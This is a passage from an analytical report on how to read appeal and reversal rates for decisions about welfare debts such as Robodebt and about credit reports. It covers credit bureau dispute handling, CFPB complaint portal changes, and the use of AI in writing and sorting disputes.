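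| Rightly treated people who win | 90 | 90 |
| Contestation rate | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Reversal rate | 35% | 35% |
| Correction rate | 4% | 40% |
| Errors left standing | 9,600 | 600 |

Both agencies would publish the same figures, 1,400 challenges and 490 reversals. A critic might take the reversal rate to mean that a third of all decisions were wrong, while an official might divide the 490 reversals by all 100,000 decisions and report an error rate of 0.49%. Both estimates would be far from either agency's true error rate.

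A random audit can distinguish the two agencies. A new team would re-decide 1,000 of the original cases from each, whether or not anyone contested them, and should find about 100 errors at Agency A and about 10 at Agency B. Chance might move these to between 80 and 120 at A and between 4 and 16 at B, so the difference would still be clear. At an hour a file, the work would take one person about six months per agency.

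To get the correction rate, the team also has to recheck the 490 reversals, because some of them overturned correct decisions. If it confirms 400, the correction rate at Agency A is 400 out of an estimated 10,000 errors, or 4%. The estimate for Agency B is rougher because it rests on so few errors. If the team had found 15 instead of 10, the correction rate would be 27% instead of 40%.

The reversal rate can also fall when an agency improves. Suppose Agency A shortens its appeal form and pays for advisers. Wronged people now contest twice as often, at 10%, and rightly treated people four times as often, at 4%, because pursuing a weak case now takes little effort. The agency receives 4,600 challenges and reverses 1,160 decisions. Its reversal rate falls from 35% to 25%, while its correction rate doubles to 8%.

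### Robodebt's appeals

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, estimates that one Robodebt in 2,000 (0.05%) was appealed to the tribunal, and describes this as the first such calculation in the world. The calculation was possible because a class action settlement had established the number of unfounded debts, which was 794,000, held by 526,000 people. The appeals were harder to count because nobody had tagged Robodebt cases. Staff had to open the debt files and look for runs of identical fortnightly earnings, which casual workers rarely have. Doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible, so no one knows how many people asked the department to reconsider and went no further.

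While the scheme was running, the public saw different numbers. YourLifeChoices, an Australian website, reported figures given to a Senate committee for July 2016 to March 2018. Of 450 people who had appealed to the tribunal's first tier, 416 had received a decision. The tribunal had set aside 141 debts (34%), varied 10 and left 265 unchanged.

Senator Rachel Siewert said the department's loss of a third of appeals should raise concerns about the other debts. A department spokeswoman answered that the debts set aside made up "less than 0.1 per cent" of reviews completed with a debt, according to SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*. That would require more than 141,000 such reviews.

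Like the 0.49% above, the department's percentage counts every debt that nobody appealed as correct. The government later conceded that averaging alone could not support a debt, so *e* was 100% for debts that rested on averaging. When every decision is wrong, reversals divided by decisions is the correction rate. The percentage the department offered as reassurance was therefore closer to a measure of how few unlawful debts the tribunal had corrected.

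The spokeswoman also pointed out that claimants could bring new evidence on appeal, so a debt the tribunal set aside was not necessarily a mistake when the department raised it. This argument is fair for appeals in general but weak here, because the department had saved labor by no longer collecting that evidence from employers.

Siewert's argument also had a gap, because Centrelink lost appeals over its older debts about as often as appeals over Robodebts. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported on 2,699 appeals against welfare debts lodged between March 2016 and March 2017, most of them probably too early to involve Robodebt. The tribunal had set aside 960 of those debts, or 36%, and varied 132. Some of these decisions were waivers for hardship. A reader with only the reversal rates would therefore not have noticed a change.

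Counts of tribunal cases differ. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told parliament there were 424 adverse decisions out of more than 500. Others have given higher and lower numbers.

| Figure | What it probably counts |
|---|---|
| 416 decided, 141 set aside (department, to March 2018) | Appeals that the department attributed to the scheme |
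| 431 against averaging, about 114 accepting it (Kyrou, 2016 to 2022) | Decisions in which the tribunal dealt with averaging |
| 424 against, over 500 in all (Department of Social Services) | Nearly the same set |
| About 210 (Carney), earlier 220 (University of Sydney) | Decisions that held the debt unlawful, not just unproven |

The 0.05% fits the adverse decisions best, since 431 out of 794,000 is 0.054%. Adding the 114 decisions that accepted averaging gives 0.07%. It is unclear how the tribunal could have left 265 debts unchanged by March 2018 but accepted averaging only about 114 times in six years. The most likely explanation is that many of the 265 cases didn't depend on averaging, for example because the claimant had produced payslips by then. If the Royal Commission's count left out all 265, the total rises to about 810, or one debt in a thousand. Later appeals of the same kind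 would raise it a little further, but Carney's conclusion that hardly anyone reached the tribunal would still hold.

Debts were also corrected outside the tribunal. SBS News reported that the government had admitted sending recovery notices to 20,000 people whom it later found to owe less or nothing. That is more than 140 times the number of debts the tribunal set aside between July 2016 and March 2018. Counting only tribunal cases would therefore badly understate how many people got relief, but the larger figure doesn't show that the department was still using the same method on everyone else.

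### When researchers helped people check their credit reports

The best evidence on uncontested errors in credit files comes from a study in which researchers removed most of the obstacles to a dispute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, published the study in 2012 and described it and a follow-up in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015).

The researchers recruited 1,001 people representative of Americans with credit files. People with low scores answered the invitations less often, so the researchers sent them more invitations and paid them $75 instead of $25. A team member reviewed all three credit reports with each participant by phone. If the participant saw an error that could affect a score, the researcher wrote a dispute letter, which the participant signed and mailed so that the bureau wouldn't know it was part of a study. At least eight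 weeks later, the team pulled the reports again.

Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) disputed something, and the bureaus changed at least one report for 206 of them. Scores changed for 129 people, falling for nine of them. The increase was enough to move 52 people, or 5% of all participants, into a better risk tier, which could mean a cheaper loan.

The same disputes yield three valid reversal rates, depending on what one counts. The bureaus changed something for 79% of the people who disputed. They changed 55% of the disputed items whose outcome the researchers knew (864 of 1,561). Ninety-seven people, or 37%, got everything they had asked for.

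The FTC treated a change to a disputed item as confirmation of an error. This is a reasonable but inexact measure, because a bureau must also delete accurate entries that it can't verify, and it may refuse to change entries that are wrong. About a year later, the researchers therefore called people who still had unchanged items. They reached 121 of 179, and 37 of those now accepted that the bureau had been right. The share of all 179 who accepted the bureau's answer could be anywhere from 21% to 53%, depending on the views of the people the researchers didn't reach.

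The other 84 still saw at least one error. Of these, 42 planned to give up, 38 had continued or meant to, and 4 were undecided. The people who were giving up had 93 disputes between them, counting each bureau separately, and gave these reasons:

| Reason for dropping the dispute | Share |
|---|---|
| Not important, or not interested | 40% |
| No time | 23% |
| Little hope of a change | 10% |
| Too much effort | 9% |
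| Not hurting the score | 9% |
| Not looking for credit | 8% |
| The entry may be correct | 3% |

The FTC's economists interpret this mostly as people weighing time and effort against the benefits, which makes sense when 37% of those who had won a change saw no difference in their score. Low stakes explain more than half of the answers. But time, effort and lack of hope account for another 42%, and "not interested" could cover both indifference and exhaustion. One man had a debt collection entry removed, but it reappeared on his report a year later with a larger balance. This lowered his score by 31 points and put him back below a lending threshold. He told the researchers he wouldn't pursue it because it was a waste of time.

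His case was unusual, since removed entries came back for only 2 of the 202 people whose reports the team could pull again. In an earlier government survey, 13% of people who had won a removal said the entry had returned. Comparing actual reports gives better evidence, because people may misremember or mistake a similar entry for the old one.

People also mistook some correct entries for errors. Of 78 participants who had said that a loan or card account wasn't theirs, 14 later recognized it or thought it might be. The FTC reports this as 18%, but the researchers reached only 51 of the 78, so it was 27% of those reached.

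A bureau could not tell from its own records the 42 people who gave up from the 37 who agreed with it, because neither group writes again. The participants also had a researcher to find the errors and draft the letters. People without that help probably contest less, but how much less is unknown.

### Who disputes

A study of ordinary disputes gives some idea of who files them. The CFPB's *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, published in 2021, used records of car loans, student loans, credit cards and store cards opened between 2012 and 2019. It looked for dispute flags, which are notes on an account saying that the consumer disputes it. (These have nothing to do with the flags that welfare agencies use to pick claimants.)

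Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues report on credit report disputes* (2021) reports that people who disputed credit report entries tended to be younger and were much more likely to have had a low credit score when they opened the account. The CFPB also reported that 2.8% of car loans in majority Black areas carried a dispute flag, compared with 0.8% in majority white areas.

People with low credit scores dispute items in their files more often than people with high scores. The opposite would be true if people challenged decisions only when they had money, confidence and free time. The CFPB offered two explanations. People with low scores may have more errors in their files, and they may also see their files more often, because refusal letters tell them they can get a free copy. If the second explanation is right, the letters are working as lawmakers intended.

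The data can't show how much each explanation contributes. If 4% of car loan records in white areas contain an error and one in five people with an error disputes it, the dispute rate there is 0.8%, ignoring mistaken disputes. The 2.8% rate in Black areas could then mean that 14% of records have errors and people dispute them at the same rate, or that 4% have errors and 70% of the people affected dispute them. The remedy would be more accurate records in the first case, and helping people in white areas find their errors in the second.

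When the CFPB released the study, then-director Rohit Chopra spoke of "error-ridden" credit reports, as if the flags were errors. According to the study, however, the differences might come from how lenders report dispute flags or respond to disputes. Many disputed car loans were later closed, many student loan entries disappeared, and many credit cards stayed open with the flag removed. A car loan may have closed simply because the borrower paid it off, so these outcomes don't show whether the disputes succeeded.

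### Relief rates at the three credit bureaus

When a credit bureau answers a complaint made through the CFPB, it assigns the answer a category, such as "closed with non-monetary relief", which can mean that the company changed the credit report. ProPublica used these categories to calculate how often each company sided with the consumer. Experian granted relief on nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and on less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and was roughly half its earlier level by October. Equifax showed no similar decline.

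ProPublica linked the drops to the weakening of the CFPB under the Trump administration. The CFPB has since said that companies applied the categories differently, some using their own definition of non-monetary relief, and that it has issued a new manual to standardize their use. It also said that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024.

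Both sets of figures can be right. For example, a hypothetical split of 1 million complaints to each bureau in 2024 and 2 million to each in 2025 would fit the published totals.

| | Relief in 2024 | Relief in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experian | 200,000 (20%) | 20,000 (1%) |
| TransUnion | 400,000 (40%) | 400,000 (20%) |
| Equifax | 700,000 (70%) | 1,680,000 (84%) |
| Total | 1,300,000 (43%) | 2,100,000 (35%) |

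Total relief rises by more than half, while someone who complains to Experian has almost no chance of getting any.

Because the definitions are inconsistent, Equifax's higher rate doesn't show that it treats people better than Experian, since Equifax may use the label more freely. The inconsistency doesn't explain a fall in one company's rate unless that company changed its labeling at the time. Experian may have done so, but it did not answer ProPublica's questions about the decline.

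The bureaus blame a flood of illegitimate complaints, many from credit repair companies. More of these would lower the relief rate even if the bureaus treated legitimate complaints as before. But for this alone to cut Experian's relief rate from 20% to 1%, complaints would have had to grow twentyfold in a year. Credit reporting complaints to the CFPB grew about 38-fold, but over six years, from 2019 to 2025. TransUnion's explanation is that it now sends poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel. Any relief people get there won't appear in the public data.

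Before relief rates fell, they had risen during the Biden administration to about ten times their 2020 level, ProPublica found, after the CFPB criticized the bureaus' responses. The accuracy of credit files can't have swung that far in both directions within five years, so the rates mostly reflect how the companies handled complaints. Equifax signed its consent order just before the change of administration and was the one bureau whose rate held up. This fits the view that supervision made the difference, but Equifax is only one company and its order did not specifically mention CFPB complaints.

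To find out whether Experian changed its treatment of people or only its labels, an examiner could take a few hundred similar complaints from early 2024 and late 2025 and compare the credit reports before and after each answer.

### Why people don't challenge a decision

People often leave a decision unchallenged because it is right. When the FTC's researchers went through credit reports line by line, 739 of 1,001 people found nothing worth disputing. An institution that makes few mistakes should have a low contestation rate, so Agency B's low rate is not a scandal.

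Appeals can be rare even when the decisions are bad. Michigan's agency reversed 85% of the unappealed, computer-only fraud findings it reviewed, so the lack of an appeal there was almost no evidence that a finding was right.

Researchers who study what stops people from contesting decisions use the term "administrative burden" for the difficulty people experience in dealing with the state. The public policy professors Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide it into learning costs (finding out what one can do), compliance costs (forms, documents, travel, waiting) and psychological costs such as stress and stigma. These costs affect people differently, so two claimants with the same wrong debt can have quite different chances of getting it corrected.

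Compliance costs can deter even someone who knows her rights and isn't afraid to contest a decision. In a simple model, she contests if *p* × *D* > *k*, where *p* is the chance she thinks she has of winning, *D* is the amount at stake and *k* is the money and time a challenge takes, valued in dollars. Suppose she puts her chance at 35% and would have to lose two days' pay, worth $250, to collect old payslips. She would contest a wrong debt of $3,000, because 35% of it is $1,050, but not one of $300, because 35% of that is $105. An agency that makes thousands of small errors can therefore have a very low contestation rate without having frightened or misled anyone.

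Carney blames Robodebt's low appeal rate partly on this kind of burden. A claimant had to ask the original decision maker to reconsider, a step the department had added without any basis in legislation. Then she had to go to an authorized review officer, for which the department allowed itself 49 days and often took longer. Only after that could she apply to the tribunal. The attrition needed to get from everyone to one in 2,000 is less extreme than it sounds. If people had to notice the problem and then complete these three steps, and 15% got through each of the four, 0.05% would reach the tribunal. (Some of the people who dropped out will have won along the way.)

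Carney blames the department for two other obstacles. It avoided making the formal decision that a claimant needed before she could seek external review, so some people kept arguing with the agency or gave up. It also never appealed the unpublished rulings it lost. In the model, this lowered *p*, because other claimants didn't learn they had a good argument. The new tribunal had finalized 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025, and had published 55 first-tier and 49 second-tier decisions by the end of July.

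Resignation is different from deciding that the sum is too small to contest. YourLifeChoices quotes Carney's view that the most vulnerable people would "simply throw up their hands", assume that Centrelink must be right and pay as quickly as possible. Such a person never considers *D* or *k*, because she thinks *p* is zero or doesn't realize there is anything to contest. Carney's view is an expert's judgment rather than a survey of debtors, but it fits a scheme in which the state sent people a demand with an official figure.

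There is less direct evidence about fear, partly because people who are afraid of an agency are unlikely to tell it so. The fear can be rational. The French benefits agency is more likely to target claimants for checks if they repeatedly correct their income downward, so a well-informed claimant with a small error might decide to leave it uncorrected.

An auditor can look for signs that favor one explanation over another:

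| Explanation for a low rate | What else the auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The decisions are accurate | A random audit turns up few errors |
| People don't know | Many returned or unopened notices; challenges rise when the letter gets clearer |
| Challenging costs too much | People drop out between stages; small sums go uncontested; people with an adviser contest far more often |
| People are afraid | Those who still depend on the agency contest less than those who have left, over similar decisions |
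| People have given up | Many pay at once or stop after the first refusal, though the audit finds that their cases were good |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and none of these signs is conclusive. For instance, people who have left an agency may contest more because they have more money.

American health insurance is a useful comparison because the rates of appeal and reversal are both public. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers that the US government pays to cover mostly people over 65, and they require advance approval for many treatments. In 2024 they refused about 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, according to KFF, a health policy research organization. Patients or their doctors appealed about 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned, at least in part, about 81% of those they reconsidered. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software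 played a role.

That appeal rate is about 230 times Robodebt's. Doctors can file the appeal, the patient needs the treatment now, and the relevant records are recent. Nearly nine in ten refusals still went unchallenged, even though an appeal was very likely to succeed.

Successful appeals covered about 9% of all refusals. The share of their errors that insurers corrected could be anywhere from a little under 10%, if every unappealed refusal was wrong, to 100%, if every one was correct. It probably isn't near either end, since doctors presumably appeal their stronger cases. Some reversals also happen because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the share of appeals an insurer wins can understate how good its judgment was. Even with good data on both rates, narrowing the range would require reviewing a sample of the unappealed refusals.

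### The figures an operator needs to publish

For its contestation and reversal rates to be readable, an institution has to publish these alongside them:

- **Adverse decisions**, by type and by the role that software played. Welfare agencies should also publish the number of people they flagged and then cleared.
- **Notices that reached someone**, not just notices sent.
- **Challenges at each stage**, including internal reviews. The count should separate those the institution rejected without examining, those that people withdrew, those it settled before a hearing and those still waiting.
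- **Results by the year of the original decision.** By the end of February 2017, only 106 people had applied to the tribunal over a decision from Robodebt's online system, and a tribunal source told The Guardian that cases took at least six to eight months to arrive. Dividing that year's appeals by that year's debts made the scheme look far less contested than it would turn out to be.
- **Outcomes in categories that mean something to the person.** "Changed as requested", "changed in part", "changed in some other way" and "unchanged" would do. The unit should be clear as well, since people, disputes and disputed items gave the FTC three different success rates.
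- **Reasons for reversals**, separating wrong data, a wrong rule, new evidence, hardship and failure to verify in time.
- **Corrections made without a challenge**, such as the 20,000 Robodebt notices.
- **Results by amount, by group and by whether the person had help.** Breakdowns by group need the audit's error rate for each group beside them, or they will be as ambiguous as the CFPB's dispute flags.
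- **Changes in definitions**, with the old and new series side by side for at least a year.
- **The error rate from a random audit**, with its margin of error and the share of those errors that someone had already put right.

Most of these come from records that a well-run institution already keeps. The audit costs extra, but without it readers cannot tell whether an institution resembles Agency A or Agency B, even if it publishes everything else on the list.

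## When disputes outnumber the staff who can examine them

An easier appeal form brings in more challenges, which staff then have to review. In 2021, people disputed 37.9 million items on their TransUnion credit reports. TransUnion had 171 staff handling these disputes and complaints sent through the CFPB, or one person for every 222,000 disputed items. An employee working only on disputes for a 2,000-hour year would have had 32 seconds for each item.

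These figures come from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the House panel that also collected dispute outcomes. Equifax and Experian told the panel how many hours their staff had spent on disputes, so the two companies' averages don't depend on an assumed working year.

| Bureau, 2021 | Disputed items | Staff | Staff time per item | Staff time per item if furnishers handled the rest |
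|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 36.2 million | 1,040 | 69 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Experian | 37.4 million | 730 | 21 seconds | 46 seconds |
| TransUnion | 37.9 million | 171 | at most 32 seconds | at most 162 seconds |

The bureaus sent most disputes to furnishers. The last column shows the average if staff spent no time on those, so the real average probably lies between the two columns.

Equifax had about three minutes of staff time for each of its roughly 14 million disputes that year, and one dispute can cover several items. Equifax's hours are estimates. Staff at all three companies also had other duties, so TransUnion's 32 seconds per item is a maximum. Experian's dispute agents averaged only about 300 hours each on disputes that year. If TransUnion's staff had spent the same share of their time on disputes, they would have had five seconds per item.

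Many disputes probably got no staff time. Experian said its staff spent an average of about seven minutes on a dispute. At that rate, the staff hours it reported over three years would cover 4.8 million disputes, but people disputed 108 million items with the company in that time. At Equifax, a dispute contained fewer than three items on average. If the same was true at Experian, its staff handled about one dispute in eight and software handled the rest.

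Thirty-two seconds is reasonable for a dispute that only needs an updated balance, but a settlement letter takes longer to read. If Equifax had given every dispute ten minutes, it would have needed 1,170 full-time workers, compared with the equivalent of about 350 that it used. This would have been expensive but possible.

### Ways of coping with overload

Suppose an office can properly examine 1,000 disputes a day and receives 1,200. After 150 days it has 30,000 waiting, which is 30 days' work, so it starts to miss a 30-day legal deadline. It then has to hire more people, spend less time on each dispute, or find disputes that it doesn't have to examine.

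The credit bureaus discard many disputes that they say they don't have to examine. They may ignore disputes from third parties whom the consumer hasn't authorized, and the House panel estimated that they discarded at least 13.8 million submissions on this ground from 2019 to 2021. TransUnion reported 8.1 million for 2020 and 2021. The panel estimated 5.7 million for Equifax, based on the company's statement that about 12% of its mail doesn't come directly from consumers. Experian also rejects such submissions but doesn't count them.

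Equifax looked for letters with identical wording and format from the same zip code. Experian's criteria included similar fonts and ink colors, and a TransUnion guide told staff to look for multiple envelopes of the same size, color and type. These are sensible signs of a mass mailing, but they also fit letters from people who copied one of the CFPB's own samples, and the CFPB had seen companies dismiss legitimate complaints for that reason. Rebecca Sheppard's certified letter, which TransUnion answered with a postcard, may have failed a test like this.

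Nobody has published a check of how many discarded letters were genuine. If 2% were, the bureaus discarded 276,000 genuine disputes in three years.

The bureaus can also return complaints that come through the CFPB. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one of the three bureaus accounted for more than 90% of these. Most people with a credit file have one at all three bureaus, so fraudulent complaints should be spread more evenly. This bureau probably labels complaints as suspected fraud much more freely than the others do.

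Another way to save time is to send everyone the same answer. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) identified replies that were identical or nearly identical, and counted separately those that a bureau had used more than 1,000 times. A standard reply is fine when thousands of people ask the same question, such as why a lender's inquiry is on their report, but it can't tell someone who sent evidence what was wrong with it.

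A standard reply can also hide a dispute's outcome. From 2018, Equifax and TransUnion closed some complaints filed with the CFPB by replying that they would treat them as disputes, and the CFPB never learned the outcomes. According to figures Equifax later gave the House panel, in 2021 it left unchanged 65% of the items in these complaints, compared with 53% of the items that people disputed with it directly.

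Bureaus can also make people wait, since they have up to 60 days to answer a CFPB complaint. TransUnion used to take about 40, while Experian has taken nearly the full 60 since early 2023. By mid-2025 all three bureaus averaged more than 50 days. A longer wait eases a bureau's workload only once, because afterward it must still answer complaints as fast as they arrive. Meanwhile the disputed entry keeps the person's score down, and someone buying a house may lose it if the seller won't wait.

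The remaining option is to let software decide more cases. Equifax cut the number of people working on disputes and complaints from 1,300 to 1,040 between 2019 and 2021, and attributed this to automation. Software can compare a balance on two forms faster and more reliably than a tired clerk. But a badly written rule will produce the same error in every case it applies to, and the staff who review the remaining cases may accept the software's suggestions too readily.

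### The surge in complaints

The CFPB received about 352,000 complaints of all kinds in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Credit or consumer reporting accounted for 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, and 5.1 million of those were about Equifax, Experian or TransUnion.

One person can file several complaints with the CFPB, whose form accepts complaints about up to four companies in one session. A woman whose lender reports a false debt to all three bureaus can file four complaints in a few minutes, one about the lender and one about each bureau. If everyone who complained about a bureau in 2025 had complained once about each of the three, the 5.1 million complaints would have come from 1.7 million people. The real number could be higher or lower, because some people name only one bureau and others complain several times. The National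 Consumer Law Center (2026) mistook complaints for people when it wrote that more than 2 million people got relief in 2025, since companies report relief by complaint.

The CFPB blames the rise in complaints on credit repair companies, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, and AI tools. It also says that more people are using the system, that they file more complaints per session, and that more of them return. It hasn't published how much each factor contributed.

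Credit repair companies have a motive to flood a bureau with disputes, because the bureau must delete any entry it can't verify in time, and some accurate entries may be removed as a result. Mullins claimed on the US Chamber of Commerce's website that 95% to 98% of complaints about the credit bureaus come from such companies, but didn't explain how anyone measured this. In 2025, the companies that received complaints returned only about 9% of them as suspected fraud or as the work of an unauthorized third party. That is far below 95%, but it doesn't disprove the claim, because the companies may well have answered other complaints that they suspected.

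The CFPB's complaint counts by state are some indirect evidence of organized filing. In 2025, people in Georgia filed about 4,300 credit reporting complaints per 100,000 residents, and people in Vermont filed about 150. Georgians may have more errors in their files and more reason to check them, but these differences probably don't explain the whole 29-fold gap. Much of it must come from who files and how often.

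Real errors can't explain the growth either, because credit files did not become dozens of times worse in six years. But they can explain why so many people were ready to complain. If one in five of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files has an error, that is 40 million people. From 2019 to 2021, consumers sent at least 22 disputes directly to the bureaus for every credit reporting complaint they sent to the CFPB. Complaints to the CFPB would have risen quickly if even a small share of the people disputing with the bureaus had started using its portal too.

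### The CFPB's changes to its complaint portal

On February 4, 2026, the CFPB put several pages of warnings in front of its complaint form. Before complaining about a credit report error, people must dispute it with the credit bureau, wait 45 days, and attest that they have done both or that the dispute is over. People who complain "prematurely" are holding up others who followed the process, according to one page. The CFPB said it would stop processing a complaint if the credit bureau reported no earlier dispute, according to Banking Dive (2026).

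The bureaus' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association, had written to the CFPB a week earlier. Its *Comment Letter on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Consumer Response Intake Form* (2026) asked for changes to stop "credit washing", meaning attempts to get accurate information removed.

In June the CFPB announced more changes, which require people who create online accounts to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties to disclose that they are involved. The agency also planned to check postal addresses and was considering letting companies return complaints from people who had not disputed first or who seemed to be abusing the process.

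Much of this is defensible. Disputing first is good advice because it starts the legal deadline for an investigation and gives the consumer a basis for suing if the investigation is poor. The FCRA's special duty to review complaints applies only when the consumer appears to have disputed already. Fake complaints also take staff time away from real ones. The industry lawyer Joann Needleman said in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* that "the real disputes are getting lost in the shuffle".

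Consumer advocates object that the 2010 law that created the CFPB doesn't require anyone to go to a credit bureau first. They also say the warnings will frighten people with legitimate complaints, including those with mortgage or debt collection problems, who have to read them too. Dean Kaplan, who runs a commercial debt collection agency, agreed that extra authentication would deter legitimate complaints without doing much about frivolous ones.

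The trade group also wanted limits on complaints from a single phone number or internet address. In National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center pointed out that people without home internet file from libraries. The June announcement did not include these limits.

A more basic problem with the rule about disputing first is that bureaus and consumers disagree about whether consumers have done so. About 90% of people who complain about a bureau say they tried to resolve the problem with it first. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian confirmed one in nearly all cases, and in most months reported more earlier disputes than consumers did.

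Some consumers may be wrong or lying, but people who complain about Experian are presumably much like those who complain about Equifax, so most of the difference between the two bureaus must come from how they keep and search their records. A letter that a bureau discarded as suspicious may not count as a dispute. If the CFPB relied on such records, it could close the complaint of someone whose original dispute the bureau had thrown away. The agency says it is working with the bureaus on ways to identify earlier disputes.

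The new rule also adds delay. A bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute and gets 45 only in certain cases, but the CFPB tells everyone to wait 45 days before complaining. If the bureau then takes 50 days to answer the complaint, the consumer has waited more than three months. Some consumers will give up during that time, and outsiders won't know because, as ProPublica noted, the results of disputes sent directly to the bureaus are not public.

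Outsiders can also see less of the complaints themselves. The CFPB stopped publishing complaint narratives on August 14, 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026), arguing that they were unverified, one-sided and unfair to companies. It moved the older ones to its public records page and still collects new ones. In *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026) described repeatedly using the narratives to find stories about misconduct.

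Although the narratives were a biased sample of consumers' experience, they were the best public evidence for testing the CFPB's claim that bots and credit repair companies are flooding the system. Researchers could have searched them for copied text and compared the results by month and state.

The CFPB's annual totals stop at 2025, so it isn't yet clear what the changes have done. Complaints would fall whether the warnings deterred fake complaints or real ones. If the warnings mainly stopped fake complaints, a larger share of the rest should end in relief. But the CFPB changed its instructions for reporting relief in the same year, so the figures before and after won't be comparable.

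In October, consumer groups asked Congress for a law that would force the credit bureaus to fix errors quickly and accurately. Their letter, the National Consumers League's *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (2026), is mostly about the market for credit scores.

### AI-written disputes and AI sorting

A language model can write a dispute letter in seconds, and an AI agent can file it. In the simple model of when people contest a decision, this lowers *k*, the cost of a challenge. If *k* falls from $250 to $20, the woman with a wrong debt of $300 and a 35% chance of winning would now contest it, because her expected gain of $105 exceeds the cost. So would someone who really owes $3,000 and has a 5% chance of getting the entry deleted, because his expected gain is $150. Cheaper letters help both of them, but the cost of checking each letter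 stays the same.

This account is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of how many disputes or complaints AI wrote. The CFPB says AI tools have empowered "bad actors" to flood the system, and its evidence is that the growth in complaints coincided with the technology. The timing fits only partly. Complaints quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, but they had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

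AI probably makes the credit bureaus' old filters worse. A filter that searches for identical wording flags someone who copies a government sample letter but misses a credit repair company that has a language model write every letter differently.

Less is known about how the bureaus that receive disputes use AI. Their answers to Congress date from 2022 and mention only automation in general, so they don't show whether the bureaus now sort disputes with language models or how often such a system would be wrong. A model could improve the process by reading every document people send, including the kind that Equifax's staff mostly left unread, and pointing out contradictions that nobody now looks for.

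The danger is greater when the software decides which disputes to reject. Suppose a bureau receives a million disputes, of which 200,000 are genuine. Its software rejects 95% of the unfounded ones and, by mistake, 3% of the genuine ones. Staff then have 234,000 disputes to examine instead of a million, but 6,000 people with a real error get no review.

A safer design would let the software accept a dispute or send it to a person, but never reject one on its own. This would save less time, since staff would still have to look at 800,000 meritless disputes. The bureau could shorten that work by having the software summarize the evidence, as long as staff check the summaries against the documents often enough to notice errors.

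### Comparing the remedies

A regulator could make a credit bureau pay for every challenge that succeeds. An outside body would have to decide which challenges succeed, because the charge would give the bureau a reason to reject more of them.

The size of the charge matters too. Suppose a careful review costs $8, an automated one costs 50 cents, and one automated review in ten leaves an error that a careful one would have fixed. If only a tenth of the people affected take the case further and win, the bureau pays the charge once in 100 disputes, so careful review is cheaper only if the charge exceeds $750. If the regulator instead estimated the total number of uncorrected errors from a random sample and charged for each, a charge of just over $75 would be enough. By comparison, the $15 million penalty Equifax paid in 2025 comes to about a dollar for each dispute it received in 2021.

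Credit counselors, legal aid offices and relatives could register once and then file for several people without being mistaken for a credit repair company. This answers the objection about libraries and shared phones better than a limit on complaints per address does, and it would make it easier to act against companies that pretend to be consumers. However, registration only shows who sent a dispute, so staff could not tell from it whether a counselor is wrong or an unregistered company is right about a particular entry.

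**Sampling.** The House panel suggested that the CFPB audit a random sample of the discarded disputes and another of the completed investigations. The sample has to be large if wrongly rejected disputes are rare. In the example above, the rejected pile contains 766,000 disputes, and fewer than 1% are genuine. An auditor who examined 400 would expect to find about three genuine disputes, too few for a reliable estimate. A sample of 5,000 should contain about 39, and one person could examine it in five months at ten minutes per dispute. Sampling doesn't shorten the queue, but a regulator needs it to tell whether disputes are being sorted efficiently or carelessly.

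Credit bureaus could reduce disputes by making fewer errors. The National Consumer Law Center's *Automated Injustice Redux* recommended stricter criteria for matching incoming data to a person's file, so that fewer people acquire a stranger's debt. It also called for the bureaus to devote enough resources to disputes. With stricter matching, some accurate accounts would fail to reach the right file, including accounts that would raise someone's score. Bureaus could also drop unreliable furnishers. In 2021, the CFPB reported that some bureaus had kept using data from furnishers whose answers to disputes showed that they were no longer reliable.

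Preventing errors is the only one of these remedies that helps people who never dispute anything, but it does not stop people from disputing accurate entries. Verification and sampling suit those disputes best. A charge on the operator is worth adding only once an outside body can decide who was right.

### Early signs of overload

Official timeliness figures give little warning of overload. In 2025, companies answered 99.6% of CFPB complaints on time, because an answer can count as timely after almost 60 days. An auditor will learn more by plotting how long each case took. If the answers cluster just before the deadline, the institution has no spare time, and it will probably spend less time on each case if disputes increase.

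Discards that grow much faster than disputes are another warning sign. TransUnion discarded 37% more submissions in 2021 than in 2020, while the number of disputed items rose by less than 2% and its staff fell from 223 to 171. Credit repair companies may have sent more mail, or TransUnion may have sorted more aggressively because it had fewer staff. The auditor can test this by applying the 2020 criteria to a sample of 2021 letters.

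The auditor should compare how long staff spend on disputes with and without documents. If the times are the same, staff probably aren't reading the documents. Counting repeat challenges to the same entry is also useful, because careless review creates more work. If one in five challenges comes back, including repeats, the office handles 25% more cases than people originally brought.

A backlog can also shrink because its definition changes. In June 2026 the CFPB decided to count complaints needing manual review as backlog only after 30 days and to treat newer ones as routine work. That may be a sensible way to set priorities, but the auditor should ask for the number of cases waiting under both definitions and the age of the oldest.

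## Correcting every affected case and the system itself

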